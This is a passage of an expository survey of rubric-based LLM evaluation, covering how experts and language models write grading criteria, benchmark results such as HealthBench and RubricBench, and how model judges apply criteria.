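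The author then sets the weights. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 law and finance professionals write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. For each criterion, the professionals first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and only then picked a number within that level's range. Choosing the level first was meant to make the weights more consistent. A rubric for the landlord email might look like this:

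| Criterion | Points | Source of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the landlord to fix the leaking tap | +5 | Explicit in the prompt |
| States that the tenant reported the leak on 3 May | +5 | Explicit in the prompt |
| Has at most 150 words | +2 | Explicit in the prompt |
| Proposes a time for the repair | +1 | Implicit |
| Closes politely | +1 | Implicit |
| Invents facts | −3 | Harmful error |

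Under these weights, an email loses five points if it omits the date and two if it is too long. The rubric's author chose these numbers, and so settled the dispute between the rater who cared most about the length and the rater who cared most about the date. Another author could reasonably have chosen differently.

Finally, other people check the rubric. For PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each draft, and an independent expert later accepted 93.9% of the criteria. That figure suggests few criteria were plainly wrong. It is weaker evidence that none were missing, because the independent expert voted on each listed criterion and could easily overlook a missing one.

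Trying a rubric on real responses can reveal faults that are missed when reading it through. For example, the prompt for the rubric above doesn't say when the tenant is free. An email that suggests Tuesday morning earns a point for proposing a time, but a strict judge could deduct three points for inventing a fact. The author should add that a proposed time doesn't count as an invented fact.

### HealthBench

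HealthBench (Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, May 2025) applied this method on a large scale. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply.

According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and is labelled with one of five axes, such as accuracy or context awareness. The judge decides only whether the response meets each criterion, and the axes are used to break down the results. The conversations also fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty.

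In one conversation, a user treating a patient with hemophilia reports that a joint is still bleeding after treatment and the patient's blood pressure is falling. The criteria include calling for help within the first two sentences (+10), giving specific doses of the clotting factor (+8) and mentioning fluids to support the blood pressure (+7). A judge scoring the reply for "completeness" would need considerable medical knowledge to come up with this list.

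Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria for one conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria, including one about emergency referrals, apply to many conversations. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes the 34 as high-impact criteria that had been validated multiple times. Ravichandran and colleagues count 3,671 conversations with at least one consensus criterion that earns points.

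HealthBench therefore combines shared criteria with instance-specific criteria, the two most specific rungs of the ladder. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-generated search summaries, reports on a large subset of 41,180 criteria, of which 85% applied to one conversation and 15% were consensus criteria. About 30% described content that a response should avoid.

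ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark, also mixes shared and specific criteria, but it fixes the total at 30 per case. In a pilot, shorter rubrics missed important content and longer ones spread the score over minor details. Across its 2,500 cases, about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case.

### ResearchRubrics

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, built ResearchRubrics to evaluate deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, 20 to 43 per prompt. The prompts cover subjects such as business planning, history, consumer advice and creative writing.

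Sharma and colleagues had three people work on each prompt in sequence. The first wrote the prompt and a draft rubric, the second gave feedback until the two agreed, and the third did an independent final review. None of them used a language model to draft criteria, because the researchers worried that people who only check a model's draft would stay too close to it.

Weights run from −5 to 5. Criteria worth 4 or 5 points in either direction are mandatory, and the rest are optional. The distinction helps readers interpret a middling score, since a report with 60% of the points might lack something essential or only some polish. But basing it on the weights can give odd results. For example, the 150-word limit in the landlord rubric would be optional because it is worth only two points, even though the user explicitly asked for it.

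The "experts" were people with strong backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who were skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. They chose only subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in the subject of each prompt. This probably matters little for explicit requirements, which anyone can find by reading the prompt carefully, but it matters more for implicit ones. A historian might expect a report on the causes of a war to address a dispute that an engineer has never heard of, and two more reviewers with similar training could miss it too.

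The project took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per prompt and just over an hour per criterion. The total may include time spent grading responses to test the model judges.

### XpertBench

*Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, extends the method to professional work. Its 1,346 tasks cover finance, law, education, healthcare, engineering, computer science and the humanities. Researchers and practitioners with at least three years of experience wrote the tasks. Together they hold 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licenses. Each expert could submit up to three tasks from their own work, with a reference answer for each.

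In XpertBench, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric based on the task and the reference answer, and an expert then develops the detailed criteria. At least one other expert in the same field reviews every criterion, and senior experts check about 30% of the tasks again. In ResearchRubrics, by contrast, generalists write the rubrics without a model's draft. Neither project compared its procedure with the other's, so we don't know whether specialist knowledge makes up for the influence of the draft.

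Most XpertBench tasks have 15 to 40 criteria, called checkpoints. The average is 17, so rubrics near the top of that range must be rare. Experts label each checkpoint as essential, important or optional and give it a weight of 1 to 10 points.

One finance task is to compare the defense companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for a credit rating committee. A checkpoint worth ten points requires the ratio of Lockheed's new orders to its sales in 2023, about 1.16, and accepts answers within 2%, so a judge doesn't have to decide whether 1.15 is close enough. A seven-point checkpoint requires the response to relate the companies' most profitable divisions to their technology or market position, which takes much more judgment to grade.

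XpertBench has no negative points, so a response earns points for avoiding errors. In the sample law rubric, three of the 13 checkpoints list mistakes to avoid. Every checkpoint is worth seven points, so a judge who applied those three literally would give a blank response 23% of the points. The landlord rubric avoids this problem by deducting points for invented facts.

### Compound criteria

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine ways a rubric can fail, based on experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. These failures include compound, vague, redundant and overly rigid criteria, and badly chosen weights.

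Dixit and Hosseini (2026) tested compound criteria directly in *Are We Grading Properly?*, using HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria. Some of the criteria require "all of the following" items, and others require "at least one". Dixit and Hosseini split each compound criterion into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same model judge grade the same responses again.

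Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points out of 100 on the affected conversations, because responses could now get partial credit. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the model and the judge. A response that named one of four acceptable items now got a quarter of the points instead of all of them. If the judge had just become stricter or more lenient, both sets of scores would have moved in the same direction, so the structure of the criteria is the likely cause. The ranking of six models didn't change.

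Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundled requirements into separate items. That seems right for most "all of" criteria, but splitting an "at least one" criterion can change its meaning. If any one of four drugs would treat the patient, a response that names one has fully answered the question, but under the split rubric it would score lower than a response that lists all four. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physicians may have intended the original rule and that clinicians would have to decide which version is better.

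It is also unclear how common compound criteria are. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria as compound, but a majority of five model judges flagged only 11.3%.

### Overlapping and vague criteria

When two criteria cover the same point, one mistake lowers a response's score twice. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) therefore instructed its rubric writers to put each fact in exactly one criterion. Even reviewed rubrics can have this problem. In XpertBench's sample biology rubric, three checkpoints worth ten points each reward essentially the same explanation, that a chemical modification of the DNA prevents an enzyme from cutting it.

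Some overlap between criteria is useful, though. The hemophilia rubric also deducts ten points if the reply never directs the user to emergency help. With both criteria, a reply that gives this advice early earns ten points, one that gives it late earns none, and one that omits it earns none and loses ten. A physician could reasonably want to score these three cases differently.

Vague criteria bring back the problem rubrics were supposed to solve. If the landlord rubric said "The email is appropriate", the judge would have to decide what "appropriate" means. Aich and colleagues recommend anchoring such words with examples, thresholds or a decision rule. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study of AI research tools, the two model judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis and 21.5% of verdicts about whether a report mentioned something. As expected, they disagreed more about the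 vaguer criteria, but the difference is modest, and Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether rewriting the criteria would reduce it.

### Valid answers that the author did not foresee

Making a criterion more specific can also make it wrong. "Proposes a time for the repair" is easy to judge, but it fails an email in which the tenant asks the landlord to phone and arrange a visit, which might suit both of them better. The rubric's author could accept "a time or a way to arrange one", but only after thinking of that answer.

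For some criteria, the author can list every valid answer, such as the three winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, but this is impossible for open questions. ResearchRubrics instructs the model judge to treat the examples in a criterion as correct but not exhaustive, and to use its own judgment about other answers. This lets the judge credit valid answers that the author did not anticipate, but it also restores some of the discretion that the rubric had removed.

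Rigid criteria may be common. In Dixit and Hosseini's study, at least three of the five model judges flagged 55.9% of the physicians' criteria as rigid or misaligned with the prompt. But the judges agreed poorly on which criteria had which faults, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30, and no physicians checked the labels.

For ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues had physicians at leading hospitals write answers to 285 cases and had other physicians grade them. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. Language models met between 40% and 52% on the benchmark, but a model graded their answers. The physicians may have written short answers that left out things patients need, or the rubrics may contain many points that a competent doctor would reasonably omit. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations, so a low share of criteria met doesn't by itself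 show that an answer is unacceptable. Zheng and colleagues also report a score that gives credit only from the tenth criterion met onward, because an average can reward scattered correct points in an answer that omits key safety checks. They chose ten to match the physicians' average.

Selecting prompts for difficulty can make this problem worse. Zheng and colleagues dropped cases on which the models they tried scored above 50%. This keeps the benchmark challenging, but models also score badly when a criterion rejects good answers, so the filter favors both hard cases and cases with faulty rubrics. Physicians checked about a fifth of the remaining cases, which should have caught some of the faulty rubrics.

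### Weights and cost

Even sound criteria can have bad weights. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one point above another, and proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines instead. Aich and colleagues tested the weights in rubrics from two other benchmarks by asking a panel of five expert roles, all played by GPT-5.5, which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the criteria with more points tended to be those the panel considered less essential. Some of these mismatches may be the model's mistakes, but they are still a good reason for a second expert to check the weights.

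All of this checking is expensive. For ClinConsensus, physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case with its rubric, and reviewers another 2 to 4. Zheng and colleagues estimate the total cost at about 1.6 million yuan for 2,500 cases. That is roughly 43 yuan (about $6) per hour of physicians' time, so the estimate is either very rough or reflects very low pay. Each new prompt adds to the cost because it needs a new rubric. Chen and colleagues call the cost of relying only on experts severe. Language models can draft criteria far more cheaply, although *RubricBench* (2026) found unnecessary criteria more often in model-written rubrics than in human ones.

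## Rubrics that language models write

Experts need hours to write a rubric, but a language model can draft one in a single call, so many evaluators now let the judge model write its own. On difficult pairs of responses, however, judge models reach the right verdict much less often with generated rubrics than with expert ones.

### The basic generator

The simplest generator reads the prompt, works out what a good answer would contain and writes a few yes/no questions, often four to seven. For the landlord email, it might write these:

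- Does the email ask the landlord to fix the leaking tap?
- Does it say that the tenant reported the leak on 3 May?
- Does it have at most 150 words?
- Is it polite?
- Is it well organized?

An expert could have written the first three criteria. The last two would apply to any email, and nearly every email from a current model would pass them, so they rarely help a judge choose between two responses. The list also leaves out the implicit requirement to propose a time for the repair.

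The generator's instructions can also introduce faults. *RubricBench* prints the instructions for one generator, OpenRubrics. Their worked example is a request for five bullet points about hydration that mention no brand of water. The sample rubric checks the number of points twice, once as a requirement and once as a "pitfall", and does the same with the ban on brands. A model that imitates this example will write rubrics that penalize the same mistake twice.

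### Using sample answers to find better criteria

A rubric generator given only the prompt has to predict how the answers will differ. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* proposes recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), which starts from eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The generator writes initial criteria and splits any criterion that more than two samples meet. For example, "Is it polite?" might become "Does it thank the landlord?" and "Does it avoid blaming the landlord?"

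RRD then removes new criteria that repeat an existing criterion or favor answers from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over those from a stronger one (GPT-4o). The process stops after 15 rejections, by which time the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20.

The second filter can remove a good criterion. If the stronger model tends to write long emails, "Has at most 150 words" will favor the weaker model, and RRD will discard the criterion even though the user asked for that limit.

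With 20 narrow criteria, several may measure nearly the same thing, so RRD gives less weight to criteria that rise and fall together. The reason comes from a bound on the chance of choosing the wrong response:

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−½ · (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w is the list of weights, μ is how strongly each criterion points to the better response, and Σ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. For two equally informative criteria with equal weights, the fraction is twice as large as for one criterion if their errors are independent, which lowers the bound, but no larger if they always make the same errors. RRD can estimate Σ without knowing which responses are better, but it can't estimate μ that way, so it treats the criteria as equally informative once it has removed the correlations.

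The RRD experiments used two sets of response pairs. JudgeBench has difficult questions in areas such as math and coding, and PPE has human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the better response.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
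| RRD | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone made the judge much worse on both sets. Adding sample answers recovered most of the loss, but the gain depended on which model wrote them. On JudgeBench, RRD reached 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone and 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so the samples from Gemini, the stronger model, probably served partly as reference answers. The special weights contributed less, since RRD with equal weights still reached 70.0%.

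Sample answers don't guarantee that every criterion will be useful. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used RRD's generation prompt, without its splitting loop, on 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese. For each chat, GPT-5.2 received three reference answers and wrote 12.9 criteria on average. The researchers then discarded 34.9% of the criteria: those that all 16 tested models passed or all failed, those that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and those whose verdicts changed when they repeated the same run. Some of the discarded criteria were probably sound, because a criterion that every model passes can still describe a real requirement, even though it doesn't help rank the models.

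### Borrowing from expert rubrics

A generator can use rubrics that experts have written for similar prompts as examples. Dhole tested this method, called RubricRAG, on HealthBench with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. For each new conversation, RubricRAG finds the 20 most similar ones in a training set and gives the generator their physician-written rubrics.

Dhole then scored 300 responses with the generated rubrics and with the physicians' rubrics. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when the generator had no examples, 0.466 with randomly chosen examples and 0.545 with similar ones. For the 0.545 result, Dhole had also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning left on, as in the other two conditions, similar examples gave 0.495, so choosing similar examples accounts for only about a third of the improvement over random ones.

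The rubrics written without examples also did badly because they sometimes penalized good behavior. In one case, a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The generated rubric is vague about what she should do, and five of its ten criteria carry negative points even though they describe good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency. A reply that met all ten criteria would earn 17 points and lose 17, for a score of zero.

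This mistake may have been common. Responses averaged −0.035 under the rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. Random examples raised the average to 0.397, so the generator probably learned from them, among other things, how to use negative points. Clearer instructions might also have taught it this.

Retrieval also improved the content of the rubrics. The share of physicians' criteria with no close match among the generated criteria fell from 56% to 41%, although the share of near-duplicate pairs among the generated criteria rose from 13% to 17%. The method still needs experts to write the rubrics it retrieves.

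### RubricBench

*RubricBench*, released in March 2026, tests whether generated rubrics lead judges to the response that people preferred. Its researchers took 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The prompt combined several requirements, including unstated ones.
- The worse response looked better, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
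- The reasoning contained errors that a correct final answer could hide.

For each prompt, two experts independently wrote yes/no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The experts didn't see the pair of responses, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to them. Most rubrics have four to six criteria.

Each judge then chose between the responses under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the expert rubric. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

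| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge did 22 to 28 points better with the expert rubric than with its own. Writing their own rubrics helped most judges only slightly. DeepSeek gained 19 points, but it started well below chance, which suggests that it tended to favor the misleading responses. Its own rubric may have helped mainly by making it rely less on length and polish.

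A smaller experiment supports the view that the rubrics were at fault, not the judges. On 100 of the pairs, human raters chose correctly 92% of the time with expert rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini chose correctly 83% and 54% of the time, so using the generated rubrics reduced accuracy about as much for people as for the model.

### What the generated rubrics lacked

RubricBench also compared the criteria directly, using a language model to match the output of five generators to the expert rubrics. The generators recovered between 26% and 54% of the expert criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they wrote matched no expert criterion. Longer lists brought only modest improvement. OpenRubrics wrote 15.4 criteria per prompt and recovered 47.5% of the expert ones, while RocketEval wrote 4.4 and recovered 35.4%. CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria that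 people have chosen, recovered the most.

More computation didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, and at about 58% with repeated revision. But with just two randomly chosen expert criteria for each prompt, it reached 75.4%. A few criteria seem to decide most of these pairs, and the generators often miss them.

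RubricBench calls the unmatched criteria "hallucinations", which is too harsh. A generated criterion counts as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as the expert one. For example, the criterion "Says when the tenant reported the leak" is vaguer than "States that the tenant reported the leak on 3 May", so the two wouldn't match. If a generator split one expert criterion into two, neither half would match.

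The similarity cut-off also has a large effect on such figures. In Dhole's study, 56% of the criteria generated without examples had no counterpart in the physicians' rubrics when the cut-off was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 9% had none when it was 0.1.

Most of the generated criteria in RubricBench were reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was for the prompt, from 1 to 5. The generated criteria averaged 3.68 and the expert ones 3.83, although 17.9% of the generated criteria got the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of the expert ones. The judges' accuracy is better evidence of a problem than the matching figures, because it doesn't depend on how strictly anyone compares two criteria.

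### A rubric that reverses the right verdict

One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB's format and wanted it "to handle all the cases". No short program can do this. The expert rubric requires the response to state this limit, define which queries it supports, and provide working code for them.

The generated rubric instead treats "all the cases" as a requirement. It also requires a particular software library and programming pattern that the user didn't mention. The first response presents a partial converter as complete. The second explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers code for a limited set of queries. The expert rubric favors the second response, but the generated rubric fails it for being incomplete and favors the first.

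The generator's instructions probably contributed to this kind of failure. The OpenRubrics instructions call for a checklist of whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives", and a model that follows them will turn an impossible or harmful request into a list of requirements. On RubricBench's safety pairs, where the better response may be a refusal, Gemini-3-Flash was right 25.3% of the time with OpenRubrics and 91.3% of the time with expert rubrics. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same model wrote and applied its own rubrics by a different procedure and got 50.0% of the safety pairs right. But its accuracy on the whole benchmark was only 60.1%, compared with 58.1% with OpenRubrics, so better instructions alone seem unlikely to close the gap.

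Some of the expert verdicts are debatable. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The expert rubric requires the response to ask for the rate rather than calculate from a guess, while the generated rubric rewards a response that assumes 3% and calculates the savings. Many users might prefer a clearly labeled estimate to a question.

### Failures that remained with expert rubrics

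Even with expert rubrics, the best judges chose the wrong response about 15% of the time. In some cases the judge identified a serious failure but disregarded it. One programming rubric required a complete function the user could paste in. The judge identified that one response didn't provide it, but chose that response anyway because it explained the problem better. In another case, the rubric required the response to name a real NFL quarterback. Neither response did, and the judge picked the one that met more of the remaining criteria.

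The judge also made a mistake with the correct rubric, on a different pair of responses to the SQL request. It chose code that compiled but contained only comments where the conversion should have been.

The rubric sometimes contributed to the judge's errors. Two answers about hydration met every criterion, so the judge made up a reason that wasn't in the rubric to prefer one. People using expert rubrics also misjudged 8 of the 100 pairs, so a perfect score was probably not achievable.

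### Ordinary prompts

The gap of more than 20 points applies to pairs that the researchers chose because they mislead judges. In many of them, the worse response looks impressive but breaks a requirement. General impressions are especially unreliable for such pairs, so a list of requirements is especially useful.

Expert rubrics have less room to improve accuracy on ordinary pairs. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on three standard benchmarks of response pairs, it averaged 87.0% with no rubric, so an expert rubric could add at most 13 points. A mediocre rubric can also lower the accuracy of a judge that is usually right without one. GPT-OSS-120B's own rubrics lowered its average to 78.5%, just as rubrics written from the prompt alone had lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on PPE.

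Generated rubrics did better in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which used them to score answers to business questions. The rubric scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with human partial-credit scores, close to the agreement among the human graders. The comparison covered only ten sets of answers, so the figure is imprecise.

Each grader in that study first wrote their own rubric. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two graders' rubrics differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. In one case, the graders' scores for the same work ranged from 0% to 100%. Experts evidently write different rubrics too, and many of their criteria might not match under RubricBench's strict rule.

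### Learning criteria from human preferences

Sun and colleagues nearly closed the gap on RubricBench. They argue that rubric generators describe what good answers have in common, but a judge needs to know how two similar answers differ. Their method learns such differences from about 36,600 pairs of responses in HelpSteer3, a dataset that records which response in each pair people preferred.

A language model first looks at each pair and proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the other. The researchers merge these into a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. They then train a small network to pick out the criteria that are relevant to a prompt, and learn how much each criterion should count. To compare two responses, the system calculates:

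F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

Here αᵢ(x) is the relevance of criterion i to prompt x, and wᵢ is the criterion's general importance. The judge supplies zᵢ, which is 1 if only the first response meets the criterion, −1 if only the second does and 0 if they tie. This value includes an adjustment of 0.25 in favor of whichever response does better on the criterion. The system chooses the first response if F is positive and the second if F is negative.

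After each round of training, the researchers collect the pairs that the system got wrong or barely got right. They call these support pairs, after the borderline examples that determine the result in a support vector machine, a standard classification method. For each pair, a language model writes a plausible but worse response and proposes new criteria from the comparison. After three rounds, the bank of criteria no longer changes, and the judge applies the six most relevant criteria to each new prompt.

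With this method, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% on RubricBench, compared to 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with the expert rubrics. Four other judges reached between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same bank, so it also works for models other than the one used to build it.

Most of the improvement came from the learned weights. When the researchers kept the same six criteria for each prompt but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only about five points better than with the criteria the judge wrote for itself. The method resembles a trained predictor of human preferences whose reasons people can read, and its results are weaker evidence of whether a model can write a good rubric.

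RubricBench may also have favored the method, because it takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with the test data, but the system could still have learned that dataset's typical preferences. On the three standard benchmarks, the system scored 87.2%, almost the same as the judge with no rubric.

The learned criteria didn't reproduce the experts' decisions either. On 26.8% of RubricBench pairs, only one of the two methods was right, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one of these pairs, a student asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The learned criteria favored a tidy list of suggestions, while the expert rubric required the revised text. The learned criteria also scored lower on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5% for the expert rubrics.

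### Testing a draft before using it

Methods that don't learn from human preferences have made less progress. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates five drafts of a rubric and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. To find gaps in the rubric, a model then writes a bad answer that the rubric might miss and another answer that satisfies every criterion. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists each answer's faults and omissions, and these become new criteria. A final step removes criteria that favor the weak model or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

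On RubricBench, this pipeline chose correctly 59.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for RRD and 59.3% for an AI agent that could write rubrics by any method. The standard errors are almost two points, so the three are effectively tied. These figures leave out pairs with nearly equal scores, which makes them hard to compare with the table above. Still, they give no evidence that the gap is closing.

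Tkachenko and colleagues found clearer differences by ranking eight models' answers to each prompt on four benchmarks that have expert rubrics. Rankings from their rubrics had an average correlation of 0.428 with rankings from the expert rubrics, compared with 0.393 for RRD. In the first round of refinement, the two attempts to defeat the rubric raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.395, while choosing the best of five drafts added only 0.005. They still recommend that experts review every generated rubric.

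Trial grading can also help when the answers are files. *RubricCraft* (2026) tests rubrics for spreadsheet tasks on real attempts, then repairs them. Its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, down from 42.6% for a basic rubric from the same model. The process also turned up suspect reference solutions, and an audit judged them wrong on 11 of 19 tasks. A generated rubric may therefore conflict with an expert's answer because the expert made a mistake.

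### Models applying their own criteria

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether models apply criteria well when they have written them themselves, using a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for whole types of task: dialogue, following instructions, summarizing news and summarizing biomedical papers. They then used these criteria to score responses. The models typically wrote five to eight criteria for each type of task, such as coherence and relevance, and many of these corresponded to criteria that people had used.

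The models were fairly consistent when they applied their own criteria. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores with and without worked examples was 0.82 to 0.89 on three of the tasks, and 0.53 on biomedical summaries.

Consistency didn't ensure agreement with people, which Siro and colleagues measured using the human criteria. Without worked examples, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.81 for dialogue, about 0.5 for instructions and news summaries, and only 0.14 for biomedical summaries.

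Different models also interpreted the same criteria differently when the task required specialist knowledge. Siro and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give the same responses similar scores. On dialogue, the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81 for criteria that Llama wrote. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion that either Llama or GPT-4o wrote. Both models had listed accuracy as a criterion, but the judges disagreed about which summaries were accurate.

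## How a judge decides whether a criterion is met

To check one criterion, evaluators usually send a model judge a single message, called a grading call. For the landlord email, the message would contain general instructions, the user's request, the email, and the criterion "States that the tenant reported the leak on 3 May". The judge replies with a verdict, such as "met", and an explanation, in a short record that a program can read.

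Sharma and colleagues publish the instructions they give their judges, as do Rao and Callison-Burch. The two sets differ in ways that could change a verdict.

| | ResearchRubrics | Autorubric |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | The response, the criterion, its category and its weight | The user's request, the response, the criterion, and whether it describes something good or bad |
| Possible verdicts | Satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied | Met, unmet, cannot assess |
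| What the judge returns | Verdict, score, confidence, reasoning, quotations, missing elements | Verdict and an explanation of one or two sentences |
| Content that is only implied | Doesn't count | Can count |

Suppose a criterion requires an email to give the date the writer reported a leak, and the email, dated 5 May, says "I told you about the leak two days ago". A judge that follows Autorubric's instructions can pass the email, because the date follows from the context. A strict judge would fail it under the ResearchRubrics instructions, which allow only what is explicitly present.

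The ResearchRubrics template doesn't show the judge the user's request, so every criterion has to make sense without it. The template does show the criterion's weight, which might make the judge less likely to fail a criterion worth five points. Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether hiding the weight changes any verdicts.

For criteria with negative points, judges using Autorubric are also instructed not to count an error that a response mentions only to warn against it. They are to answer "cannot assess" only in cases such as a missing attachment, and the software leaves these criteria out of the score by default. Judges rarely choose this option. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which used the same software, three language models each made about 5,000 judgments and chose it between 12 and 29 times.

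### Reasons before or after the verdict

A language model writes its reply from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if the judge writes it first. Both of these formats put the verdict first, so the explanation can only justify a decision already made, unless the judge reasoned before starting the record. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations don't replace human review.

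*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps a judge to give reasons before its verdict. The paper tested two judges on a sample of its benchmark's 3,486 judgments, each about whether one response meets one criterion. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, so random guessing gets 50%. When the judges graded one criterion at a time, giving reasons first raised GPT-4.1's score from 75.5% to 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 69.0% to 77.4%. FLASK's judge also matched people's judgments more closely when it gave reasons first.

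GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B reason only when the prompt asks for it, but many newer judges reason by default. In the decision-model study, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced about 600 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per verdict, and GPT-5.6 Luna produced about 100. Whether the record starts with the verdict or the explanation probably matters less for these judges. Reasoning doesn't guarantee a sensible verdict, as the failures with RubricBench's expert rubrics showed.

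Some judges do well without writing reasons. The study compared its three language models with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. On RiceChem, a set of chemistry students' answers graded by teaching assistants, Jev matched the human verdict 81.0% of the time and the Decider 80.3%, while the language models ranged from 76.1% to 79.2%. On HealthBench, where physicians supplied the verdicts, the decision models scored 77.1% and 75.4%, and the language models ranged from 70.4% to 79.6%.

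Jev graded both benchmarks for two cents, while the language models cost between $0.51 and $3.88 when they graded one criterion at a time. Across nine sets of human judgments, each decision model was significantly less accurate than a language model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Decision models are built to classify, so these results don't show that an ordinary language model can skip its reasoning without losing accuracy. Decision models also give developers no explanation to check.

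### Two-way, three-way and graded verdicts

If a criterion requires an email to give the date the tenant reported the leak, and the email says "in early May", a judge with only two options has to mark the criterion as either met or not met. A three-way format lets it answer "partially satisfied".

Sharma and colleagues compared two-way verdicts with three-way verdicts, which allow partial credit, by checking model judges against nine human annotators on 303 research reports. Macro F1 between the judges and the annotators was 0.72 to 0.76 with two-way verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three-way verdicts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making scores better at distinguishing good reports from bad ones.

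Macro F1 over two categories and macro F1 over three aren't directly comparable, though. If the categories are equally common, a judge that guesses at random gets about 0.50 with two categories and 0.33 with three. The researchers also produced the two-way verdicts by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", and merging can raise macro F1 by itself. Suppose a person and a judge each give 100 verdicts:

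| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: satisfied | 48 | 8 | 4 | 60 |
| Person: partially | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Person: not | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

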